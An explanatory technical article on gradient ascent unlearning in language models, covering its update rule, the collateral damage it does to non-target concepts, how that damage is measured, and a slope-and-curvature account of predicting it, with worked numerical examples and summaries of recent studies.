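# Gradient ascent unlearning: damage to other concepts and how to predict it

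## Gradient ascent unlearning and the terms needed to follow it

Gradient ascent unlearning is a method for removing selected knowledge from a trained language model. An engineer chooses text that the model should no longer reproduce or answer questions about, then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts that text badly. The method is simple and takes little compute. Its main drawback is that an update against one subject often makes the model worse at others that depend on the same weights. Researchers call this collateral damage, and some have recently begun trying to predict which subjects it will affect before running the update.

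### How training lowers the loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may hold about 50,000 tokens. The lecture slides *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) use the phrase "Thanks for all the" as an example. The model assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other possible next word, and these probabilities add up to 1.

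Training compares these probabilities with real text. For a single token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. For a passage of T tokens, with θ standing for all the weights, the losses add up:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T

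This is the cross-entropy loss, which many papers call the negative log-likelihood. Dividing it by the number of tokens makes long and short passages comparable, and raising e to the power of that average gives the perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options. If an update multiplies the perplexity of a passage by five, the average loss has risen by about 1.6, whatever its starting value.

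The gradient says how to change the loss. For each weight it holds one number, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while all the others stayed put. Taken together, these numbers give the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, and training goes the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

Suppose a weight is 0.200, its entry in the gradient is 3, and the learning rate is 0.01. The step moves the weight to 0.170. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so steps have to be small, and the computer calculates a new gradient after each one. Course slides from Vassar (2025) call this training self-supervised because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody needs to label it.

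### Reversing the rule

Gradient ascent unlearning keeps all of this machinery and flips one sign. The engineer computes the loss on a forget set, the data whose knowledge the update should remove, and steps uphill:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of the loss on the forget set

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) writes this update as θ′ = θ + η∇L_F(θ), where η is the learning rate and F is the forget set. The weight in the example above would now go from 0.200 to 0.230. Some papers instead negate the loss and minimise it, which produces the same update.

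Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the usual rationale for gradient ascent. The model learned the forget set by descending its loss, so ascending that loss should roughly undo the learning. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) challenge this argument in their survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, because a model's weights are not a sum of separate contributions that can be subtracted document by document. Each training step started from weights shaped by earlier text, and later text changed the result further. Ascent from the finished model therefore does not retrace the path that training took.

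The gradient ascent rule has no term for text outside the forget set, so it doesn't account for harm done elsewhere. It also has no natural stopping point, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the right token approaches zero. Somebody has to decide when to stop, and running it too long ruins all of the model's output.

### Why anyone wants to unlearn, and why not retrain

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it, including names, addresses and phone numbers. In 2021 the South Korean chatbot Iruda became the first AI system to face a lawsuit under that country's Personal Information Protection Act, after it generated people's exact home addresses and bank account numbers. European and Californian law gives individuals a right to have their data deleted, and Shankar and colleagues report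 that Italy's data protection authority invoked the European version when it suspended ChatGPT in 2023. Copyright is another motive, since a model may reproduce passages from novels such as the Harry Potter series. Developers also worry about hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge of biological weapons. Some of these requests are harder to state precisely than others. Dangerous biology is harder to specify than a phone number, which is one string of digits, because it overlaps with the biology that students and doctors need.

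Ideally, one would delete the unwanted text from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, estimate that this would take one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, roughly 900 days, compared with about 0.001 days, or a minute and a half, for unlearning. Deletion requests also arrive one after another, and each would require a new training run.

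### Where the method came from

Jang and colleagues brought gradient ascent to language models to make them forget specific passages. Earlier work on unlearning in deep networks had mostly tried to make image classifiers forget a whole class of pictures, such as cats. Jang and colleagues used three versions of GPT-Neo, an openly available model, and 200-token passages that the models were known to have memorised. They ran gradient ascent on 32 passages at a time, with a learning rate of 0.00005.

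They measured forgetting in two ways. For extraction likelihood, they gave the model the opening of a passage, let it continue, and counted how many ten-token runs in its continuation also appeared in the rest of the real passage. Memorisation accuracy was the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was right. They counted a batch as forgotten once both measures had fallen to their averages for text the model had never seen. The table gives scores before and after unlearning, averaged over five random draws of passages. The dialogue score, F1, measures word overlap with a reference reply.

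| Model size (weights) | Extraction likelihood (%) | Accuracy on nine classification tasks (%) | F1 on four dialogue tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

Jang and colleagues concluded from the bottom row that larger models forget with little or no general harm. Their other experiments support this conclusion less well. Forgetting 128 passages at once degraded models of every size, although forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 caused almost no loss. The kind of text mattered too. Ten rounds of ascent on eight passages from United States patents cut the 1.3-billion-weight model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 56.6% to 45.9%. The same treatment with eight passages from the Enron company's emails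 lowered accuracy by less than one point. Extraction likelihood ended at zero in both cases, so the amount forgotten, at least by that measure, cannot explain the gap.

### What it is used for now

Researchers in 2026 mostly run plain gradient ascent for comparison. Kim and colleagues call it "a representative unlearning baseline" and use it to study badly chosen forget sets. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) tests three algorithms, and gradient ascent raises perplexity far more than the other two. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark of concepts with both harmful and benign uses, shows why few would use gradient ascent alone. It gave the lowest or joint lowest score on the harmful questions for every model tested, as intended, but its score on the benign questions, between 0.09 and 0.13, was also lower than the untouched model's.

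The method survives more successfully as a component. A common recipe adds ordinary training on a retain set, meaning data that the engineer uses during unlearning to hold performance in place. Each update then descends the loss on the retain set while it climbs the loss on the forget set:

θ′ = θ − η_R∇L_R(θ) + η_F∇L_F(θ)

Here R is the retain set, and each half of the update has its own learning rate. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) sets the ascent rate to a fraction of the descent rate because ascent can make training unstable. Researchers usually call the general recipe gradient difference, or GradDiff. Zhang and colleagues' negative preference optimization is also related, since its update becomes plain ascent as one of its settings approaches zero. According to *RepSelect*, forgetting alone is simple and can be done with ascent, but preserving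 the model's general capabilities at the same time is harder.

### What stands for a concept

The concept that an engineer wants to remove is the target concept, and any concept that should survive is a non-target concept. Zhang and colleagues divide the training corpus into a forget set, which is the part to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. The ideal result is then the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced, though other reference models are possible. In practice, engineers often have no access to the training corpus, so their retain set is a modest sample and their forget set is a guess at what the model has learned.

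Kim and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a model that had memorised some of the facts in TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The forget set contained five memorised facts about each of 20 authors. After 60 steps, the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers had dropped from 0.995 to 0.312. For five other memorised facts about the same authors, which were not in the forget set, it fell from 0.996 to 0.624. It fell almost as far for facts about entirely different authors, from 0.995 to 0.658, so the update had singled out the 100 question-and-answer pairs rather than the 20 people. When the forget set also included an equal number of facts that the model had never learned, the probability for the known facts in the set ended only slightly lower, at 0.292, while the probability for facts about the other authors fell to 0.412.

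"Concept" thus means whatever passages or questions a researcher chooses to represent it. Su and colleagues sort Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by topic and draw forget sets of 50 passages. On the forget sets, ascent multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by about five. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions they wrote from the same passages fell from 61.4% to 52.1%. The loss looks nearly total when measured by perplexity but much smaller when measured by accuracy, even though the models and source text are the same.

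The form of the question can matter even more. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) broke the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster into 25 facts. They asked about each fact directly, in reverse (giving the detail and asking for the event), and indirectly, through clues that never name the event. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model showed no knowledge of it under any phrasing tested. One method they tested, RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on the forget set and does not use gradient ascent. On direct questions, it seemed to have left 4% of the facts in place. The figure was 80% with indirect questions included, and 100% on reversed questions. *RippleBench* (2025) found something similar for hazardous biology. Across several unlearning methods, accuracy fell much less on questions that covered the same underlying topic in a different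 form than on the exact test items.

Neighbouring concepts, like the target, are represented by particular texts. A claim that unlearning spared or harmed chemistry is therefore about the particular chemistry texts tested, and different texts might give a different result.

The Challenger experiment also shows the basic problem at a small scale. Peleg and colleagues applied GradDiff to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using an existing dataset of forget and retain questions, to remove knowledge of the disaster. Accuracy on questions about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the accident, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to 0%. Accuracy also fell, from 70% to 42%, on questions that only shared a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed. GradDiff trains on retain data to protect other knowledge, but accuracy on general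 questions, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination, still fell from 86% to 64%.

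## What counts as collateral damage

If a model trained to forget the Challenger disaster also forgets the date of Caesar's assassination, that is clearly collateral damage, because nobody wanted that fact removed. Losses of related knowledge are harder to classify. For example, two of the astronauts who died in the accident had flown on Challenger before, and the model might get worse at questions about those earlier flights. Some people would call that collateral damage, while others would see it as part of the forgetting.

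Collateral damage is the loss of performance that an unlearning update causes on non-target concepts. Measuring it requires choosing which model to compare the unlearned one with, which facts count as non-target, and how to measure performance. Different choices can produce different estimates of the damage for the same model.

### The model to compare with

The obvious comparison is with the original model, just before unlearning. Let M(θ; C) be the score of a model with weights θ on concept C, where higher is better. If θ₀ is the original model and θ_u the unlearned one, then:

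damage relative to the original = M(θ₀; C) − M(θ_u; C)

The alternative is a model θ_r, retrained from scratch without the forget set:

damage relative to retraining = M(θ_r; C) − M(θ_u; C)

The two differ by M(θ₀; C) − M(θ_r; C), which is what a model loses from never having been trained on the deleted text. Suppose the forget set consists of articles about Marie Curie, and accuracy on questions about radioactivity drops from 80% to 50% after unlearning. The damage relative to the original is 30 points. But the articles also explained some physics, so a model retrained without them might score only 70%. In that case, ten of the 30 points come from deleting the articles, and a method that imitated deletion perfectly would lose them too. The other 20 are collateral damage relative to retraining. If the unlearned model had scored 75%, it would have lost five points relative to the original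 but none relative to retraining, and it would still be benefiting from text it was supposed to forget.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, argue that an unlearned model should be compared with one retrained without the forgotten data. They define collateral forgetting as an unnecessary worsening of predictions that retraining would have preserved. They measure it example by example, because a good average can hide severe failures on a few examples. In one experiment, they made an image classifier forget the nines in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The closer another digit was to nine in the network's internal representation, the further its accuracy fell below the retrained model's. They prove a similar result for linear regression.

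Retraining a large language model takes far more compute than retraining a small image classifier. Su and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unlearning experiment that differ in how practical retraining is. In the first, researchers fine-tune a model on new material, such as TOFU's invented authors, and then try to remove part of it. They can produce a retrained reference by repeating the fine-tuning without that part. In the second, the target is something the model learned in its original training, such as the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP question set. Peleg and colleagues prefer the second kind because a deployed model's knowledge of a target is entangled with everything else it knows, and recently added facts don't reproduce that entanglement well.

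For knowledge from the original training, retraining a model without the target to serve as a reference is usually impractical. It would also require finding every document that mentions the target, since a model retrained on the remaining documents might still know the fact. Language-model studies therefore often use the original model as the reference. For example, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports losses relative to each model's own loss before unlearning. The perplexity ratio, which divides perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before, uses the same reference. These figures may include some degradation that retraining would also have caused.

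### Which facts should go with the target

Peleg and colleagues describe unlearning as an "asymmetric generalization problem". The target is a short list of facts, 25 in the Challenger case, but the model has to forget each one however someone asks about it. They call it under-forgetting when a fact comes back under a new phrasing or an indirect question. The model should keep everything else it knows, which nobody can list. They call damage to this other knowledge over-forgetting, which is essentially collateral damage measured against the original model.

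Nobody can list everything a model should keep, so the choice of retain set largely determines what the model will forget. The GradDiff run on Challenger described earlier trained on direct questions about the disaster, plus retain questions about five groups of related topics. Accuracy on the retain questions rose from 27.7% to 44.9%, but accuracy on new questions about the same groups of topics fell from 36.0% to 13.6%. An engineer who checked only the retain set would have concluded that unlearning had improved the model's knowledge of the surrounding subject. Accuracy also fell from 36% to 6% on questions that resembled the forget set only in form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

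Peleg and colleagues then trained GradDiff on a richer dataset that added reverse questions about the disaster and retain questions that shared words or sentence patterns with the forget set. Average accuracy on the knowledge to be kept was 45.2%, compared with 23.8% for the earlier run and 51.1% for the untouched model. The model also forgot more of the target. Because the forget and retain questions both changed, the comparison doesn't separate their effects, but it does show that where the engineer draws the boundary affects both the damage and how it is counted.

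That boundary is hard to draw for a novel's hero and its author. IBM's *Mengajar model bahasa besar untuk “melupakan” konten yang tidak diinginkan*, an explainer in Indonesian, describes how Microsoft researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by naming him as the protagonist of J. K. Rowling's fantasy series. Afterwards, it described him as a British actor, writer and director.

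Whether the new answer is a success depends on the unlearning request. A copyright claim concerns the text of the novels. A model retrained without them would still identify Harry Potter correctly, because reviews, encyclopaedias and newspapers mention who he is. Under that request, the new answer is collateral damage relative to either reference. If the request is to remove the whole fictional world, the same answer counts as forgetting, even though it is made up.

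The unlearning request covers some facts about Rowling but not others. Her birthplace and her crime novels have nothing to do with it, but the answer to which fantasy series made her famous is the target. It makes more sense to sort individual facts than names, as Peleg and colleagues do in their tests. Two of their other topics are Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, where the model should forget sensitive details and keep the rest of what it knows about the person.

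Hazardous virology is harder still, because a single fact often can't be classed as either dangerous or ordinary. Knowing how a virus enters a cell helps with vaccine design and, potentially, with misuse. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, attributes much of the damage in such fields to this overlap. Harmful and legitimate work share vocabulary and sentence structure, and the model represents them in similar ways. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has acknowledged that general knowledge and certain dual-use capabilities may be too closely linked for any technique to separate fully. If so, someone has to decide how much ordinary biology to give up. All of that loss would count as collateral damage, but the term would not imply that a better algorithm could avoid it.

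### Perplexity, accuracy and written answers

Measuring perplexity requires only passages about the concept, and the measure is sensitive to small changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is easier to interpret but can miss a large change. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.70 and each of three wrong options 0.10. After unlearning, the right option has 0.40 and the others 0.20 each. The model still answers correctly, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its loss on that answer has risen by 0.56 and its perplexity by a factor of 1.75.

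Accuracy can also exaggerate how much a model has lost. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that a method can lower multiple-choice accuracy just by disturbing the ranking of a few candidate tokens at one position. Neither measure shows whether the model can still write a useful paragraph. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its experiments on controlling access to dual-use knowledge, which measured next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks.

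Free generation tests that ability more directly, but it requires a way to grade the text. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares the unlearned model's answers with the original model's using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L is quick to compute and repeatable, but a correct answer in different words scores lower. A second language model can grade the answers instead, which handles rewording better but adds that model's own errors.

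Any measure also needs a threshold for deciding whether a model passes. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) counts an unlearned model as verified if its ROUGE-L score on the forget set is below 0.10 and its retain performance is at least 80% of the original model's. Gradient ascent passed for all three concepts tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. A model can pass this test after losing up to a fifth of its retain performance. The ROUGE-L threshold isn't demanding either, since the original model already scored below 0.10 on two of the three concepts.

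### Knowledge holes

The most detailed attempt to find damage through written answers comes from Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt with four properties:

- it is a valid, well-formed question;
- the original model answers it well;
- the unlearned model answers it badly;
- the forget set does not contain the answer.

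They looked for holes in two kinds of knowledge, adjacent and latent. To test what they call adjacent knowledge, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. For example, if a harmful passage contained the word "mix", a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. To test latent knowledge, which may be further from the forget set, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. The reward was zero for an invalid question and 10, the maximum, for a valid question that produced gibberish. Extra rewards for variety discouraged the model from repeating one successful question.

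Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on models with seven billion weights. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. LLMU combines ascent with ordinary training on retain data and also trains the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful prompts. NPOGD adds training on retain data to negative preference optimization. The researchers used each of these three methods to make a model forget 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons, and continued training until a classifier found no harmful responses to those samples. For the fourth method, RMU, they used a published model that had already unlearned hazardous biology.

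A language model then graded each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete reply. The table also includes scores on two standard benchmarks, MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and MT-Bench (a graded test of written replies).

| Method | Adjacent questions, average grade | Adjacent answers graded 1 (%) | Latent answers graded 1 (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
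| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 0 → 75.2 | 0.6 → 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 0 → 38.5 | 0.3 → 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 0 → 31.7 | 1.0 → 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 6.0 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 0 → 45.7 | 0 → 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.3 → 7.0 |

Ko and colleagues kept only the latent questions that had earned the maximum reward, so nearly all of them were bound to fail. The 98.7% result shows that a search can find many harmless questions that break the model, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet one. The adjacent questions are better evidence of that, because the researchers wrote them without reference to any unlearned model. Between about a third and three quarters of the answers to them received the lowest grade.

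The claim that standard benchmarks miss these holes fits RMU best. Its benchmark scores barely moved, yet the unlearned model could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. The two ascent methods did show warning signs on benchmarks. MMLU scores fell by only about two points, but MT-Bench scores fell by 18% for GAKL and 24% for LLMU. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, went up for all three methods that had used its questions as retain data, much as scores on the retain questions did in the Challenger experiment.

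The fourth property in the definition also determines which losses count as damage, and not always sensibly. RMU's forget set came from biomedical papers, which contain plenty of harmless text. If the answer to a harmless question appeared in those papers, losing it counted as intended forgetting rather than a hole. Filtering cut the adjacent questions for RMU from 1,000 to 105, and Ko and colleagues think the likely reason is this overlap between harmless questions and the forget set. Their count may therefore leave out some of the ordinary biology that matters most to a student.

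Researchers have since looked for similar holes in models that handle images as well as text. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) takes patterns from answers in the forget set, such as giving a solution step by step, and applies them to harmless subjects. It measures both answer quality and how often the model refuses, because users also lose out when the model refuses to explain a recipe.

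### Lost or only suppressed

When a model answers a question wrongly after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there while some other change keeps it out of the output. In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a way to tell these cases apart for target knowledge. An evaluator retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts, then tests it on others that it couldn't infer from the first set. If it answers those correctly too, the weights still contained them.

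Later work suggests that suppression is common. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows programme examined 23 public models that had undergone unlearning to remove knowledge of cyberattacks. Most appeared to have lost this knowledge on the usual multiple-choice test. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had got right. In models unlearned by gradient ascent and some related methods, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and disappear near the end. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) also found that changing the questions could expose information that standard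 tests had missed.

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* found target information in the internal activity of models unlearned by various methods, even when it no longer reached the output. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes unlearning that trains neurons to block the target knowledge instead of removing it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied gradient ascent and two other methods in networks small enough to read each concept directly from the weights. The supposedly erased concepts remained in the weights and could resurface after further training on other material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that a model retrained without the target should not recover it from harmless further training, whereas unlearned models tend to.

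Almost all of this evidence concerns targets. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) has the closest test for non-target concepts, because it measured recovery on the retain set as well as the forget set. In one experiment, gradient ascent combined with retain training and restricted to influential weights modestly damaged performance on the retain set, and further training partly reversed the damage. This is consistent with some of the loss being suppression. But the unlearning had already used the retain set, and one version also used half of it as recovery data, so the result may not apply to concepts that the engineer never thought to include.

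Ko and colleagues' attempts at repair are just as hard to interpret. They trained the LLMU model on harmless questions it had failed, and in one version its average grade on adjacent questions returned to 7.2, almost the original level. Harmful responses to the forget set also rose from none to 90%. Since the repair questions were harmless, the unlearning had probably suppressed much of the target knowledge rather than erased it. The harmless knowledge might have resurfaced in the same way, or the model might have relearned the answers, because the researchers tested it on the same questions they used to train it.

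Nobody appears to have run a test like Deeb and Roger's on non-target concepts. It would involve teaching a damaged model half of the chemistry facts it could no longer recall, then asking about the other half. If the model also recalled those, a short repair might restore a whole subject without anyone knowing exactly which facts were missing. Otherwise, someone would have to find each missing fact and teach it again.

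## How a step against one concept changes the loss on another

Interference is the change that an update against one concept causes in another concept's loss. For a single small step, its approximate size depends on the gradients of the two concepts and the curvature of the second concept's loss. Because of curvature, a concept that looks safe at the first step can be the most damaged by the fifth.

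### Slope and curvature

Let L_c be the average loss on passages about a non-target concept c. An ascent step adds ηg_f to the weights θ, where g_f is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and η is the learning rate. Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives at that point. For L_c it gives:

L_c(θ + ηg_f) − L_c(θ) ≈ η(g_f · g_c) + ½η²(g_f′H_c g_f)

The left side is the interference, and a positive value means that the concept got worse.

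The first term on the right depends on slope through the dot product g_f · g_c, where g_c is the gradient of concept c's loss. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if the direction that raises the forget loss also raises the loss on c, negative if that direction lowers it, and zero if the two gradients are perpendicular. For the forget set itself, the dot product is g_f · g_f, a sum of squares, so a small enough ascent step always raises the forget loss. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses the same kind of dot product, called the G-effect, to compare how different unlearning objectives affect performance.

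The second term corrects for the change in slope as the weights move. H_c is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which one entry of the gradient of the loss on c changes with one of the weights. The prime in g_f′ means the forget gradient is written as a row, so g_f′H_c g_f is a single number. That number measures how sharply the loss on c bends upward or downward along the forget gradient, multiplied by the square of that gradient's length.

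Training lowers a concept's loss until little slope remains. If the loss on c has reached a minimum, g_c is zero, so the first term predicts no interference from any forget set. The second term can't be negative at a minimum, and it is zero only if the loss has no curvature along g_f. To second order, then, the step can only raise the loss on c or leave it unchanged. An engineer who looked only at the first term would miss this and conclude that the best-learned concepts are the safest.

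*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) constructs a change to the weights that leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order, but the remaining error depends on the curvature of that loss. If the retain gradient is already zero, the constraint has no effect and the construction returns the forget gradient.

A zero gradient can also hide damage within a concept, because g_c is an average over passages. Suppose a step raises the loss on one chemistry passage by 1.0 and lowers it on another by 1.0. The first term for chemistry as a whole is zero, even though the model has become much worse at half the material.

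At a minimum of the total training loss, the gradients of all the training text add up to zero, so the forget set's gradient is exactly opposite to the sum of the others. The first ascent step then lowers the total loss on everything else, to first order, even if it raises the loss on some concepts. Large language models don't usually finish training at an exact minimum, but the example shows why the average loss on the remaining text is a poor guide to the loss on any one concept.

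### Three concepts and five steps

A model with two weights can show how the two terms compete. Let g_f be (3, 4) and η be 0.1, so one ascent step adds 0.3 to the first weight and 0.4 to the second. The losses on concepts A and C have slope but no curvature. The loss on concept B is at a minimum with Hessian diag(0, 4), so it is flat along the first weight and curves upward along the second.

| Concept | Gradient before unlearning | Curvature | Change in loss after one step | Change after five steps |
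|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | none | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| B | (0, 0) | diag(0, 4) | +0.32 | +8.0 |
| C | (0, −1) | none | −0.4 | −2.0 |

For A, the dot product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and multiplying by 0.1 gives a rise in loss of 1.0. For C, the dot product is −4, so the loss falls by 0.4. The loss on B has no slope, so its entire change comes from curvature, which is ½ × 0.1² × (4 × 4²) = 0.32. If these are average losses per token, one step multiplies perplexity by about 2.7 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.67 for C.

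The last column assumes that g_f stays the same, so that five steps add 1.5 and 2.0 to the weights. The changes for A and C are five times as large as after one step. The change for B is 25 times as large, because it depends on the square of the distance the weights move. After three steps, the loss on A has still risen slightly more than the loss on B (3.0 against 2.88), but after four steps the loss on B has risen more (5.12 against 4.0).

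The damage to B depends on the total distance the weights must move before the model has forgotten enough, so a smaller learning rate doesn't avoid it if the engineer compensates with more steps. Ten steps at 0.05 move the weights exactly as far as five steps at 0.1, and B again loses 8.0.

Recalculating the gradients during the run reveals the problem. After one step, B's gradient has changed from zero to (0, 1.6), and the first-order term for the second step is 0.64. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that accounts for the difficulty of examples, treats the curvature term as an error and recomputes the first-order approximation at every iteration. This works for tracking a run in progress, but a forecast made before the run would have only B's original gradient, which is zero.

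Unlearning one concept can make the model better at another, as it does for C, and something similar happens in ordinary training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) estimated how each piece of text used to train GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had changed the loss on separate validation text. About 16% of the pieces had negative estimated value, meaning that training on them made the validation loss higher than it would have been without them. Much of this text was noisy. To first order, ascending the loss on such text instead of descending it would have lowered the validation loss. The gain is limited because a loss can't fall below zero, so C's loss can fall by 2.0 only if it started at 2.0 or higher.

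### Finding the curvature without the Hessian

The formula needs only one number computed from the Hessian, and two extra measurements of the loss are enough to estimate it. This avoids storing the full Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, far too many to store. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, move the weights a short way forwards and backwards along the planned update, measure the retain loss in both places, and fit a quadratic curve through those two values and the current one. They use the curve to choose a learning rate.

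Taking the same step forwards and backwards along the forget gradient can separate the two terms for any concept. Half the difference between the forward and backward loss changes is the first-order term, and half their sum is the curvature term. In the two-weight example, A's loss changes by +1.0 forwards and −1.0 backwards, so its first-order term is 1.0 and its curvature term is 0. B's loss rises by 0.32 in both directions, so its first-order term is 0 and its curvature term is 0.32.

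Bu and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, and found that quadratic curves fitted its losses well at most stages. The curvature along the update was positive in most iterations. This supports using a second-order approximation for language models. But they plotted the retain loss along the retain gradient and the forget loss along the forget gradient, so the plots don't directly test interference, which is the change in one concept's loss along another's gradient.

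*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same expansion to bound the change in the loss on material to be kept. If the update moves the weights a distance s, the bound has the form Gs + ½Ms², where G is an upper limit on the length of the gradient and M is an upper limit on the curvature. Both should be small for a pre-trained model near a minimum of that loss in a fairly flat region, which would limit the damage to well-learned concepts.

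But the bound ignores direction. In the example, one step moves the weights a distance of 0.5. The bound is about 1.12 for A, close to the actual increase in loss of 1.0. It is 0.5 for both B and C, although B's loss rises by 0.32 and C's falls by 0.4. The bound can rule out severe damage if the update is small enough, but it can't identify which concept will be damaged most.

### What the approximation leaves out

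The formula omits third and higher derivatives, which matter more as the weights move further. It also describes a single step from the current weights. The five-step figures above also depend on g_f staying fixed, but gradient ascent recalculates it at each step, and it can grow.

For single steps of ordinary training, the approximation is good. Wang and colleagues tested it on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, comparing the predicted and actual changes in validation loss for random subsets of a training batch. With a learning rate of 0.001, the error was generally below 5% using the first term alone and below 2% using both terms. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it was generally below 10% and 4%. Although smaller steps should make the approximation better, Wang and colleagues attribute the larger percentages to numerical error and to dividing by a very small change in loss.

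These results are less reassuring for a concept like B. The averages exclude the most extreme 20% of cases because relative error becomes very large when the actual change is close to zero, as it is likely to be for a concept with almost no gradient. The tests also used single steps of gradient descent on ordinary training text, while an unlearning run may take dozens of ascent steps.

The prediction also omits the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a weight update. Many language models are trained with Adam, which keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides each weight's update by a measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, this moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount. For g_f = (3, 4) and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights would move by roughly (0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.3, 0.4). For a fourth concept with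 gradient (−1.2, 1) and no curvature, plain ascent raises the loss by 0.04 but Adam lowers it by 0.02, so a prediction that ignores the optimizer can have the wrong sign.

The discrepancy can be large. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, trained the same model on the same data with plain gradient descent and with Adam, and estimated each example's contribution to performance by retraining on many random subsets. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.06. For the less compute-intensive method of estimating contributions under Adam from products of plain gradients, their main reported correlation with the true contributions is 0.11. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.74 for such estimates, so the size of the error is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues had used plain gradient products for a model trained with Adam and considered them effective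 in practice.

The remedy is to replace ηg_f in the formula with d, the weight change that the optimizer will actually make. The interference is then approximately d · g_c + ½d′H_c d. Ding and colleagues used a first-order version of this estimate, which had a correlation above 0.99 with measured changes in performance. Their experiments also concerned ordinary training, but the same algebra applies to gradient ascent.

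The concept's gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, so an update perpendicular to the gradient of 50 chemistry passages may not be perpendicular to the gradient of chemistry as a whole. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* proves that, for its own construction, the remaining first-order effect is no larger than the sampling error in the retain gradient. So a small or unrepresentative sample can leave substantial interference even when the calculated dot product is zero.

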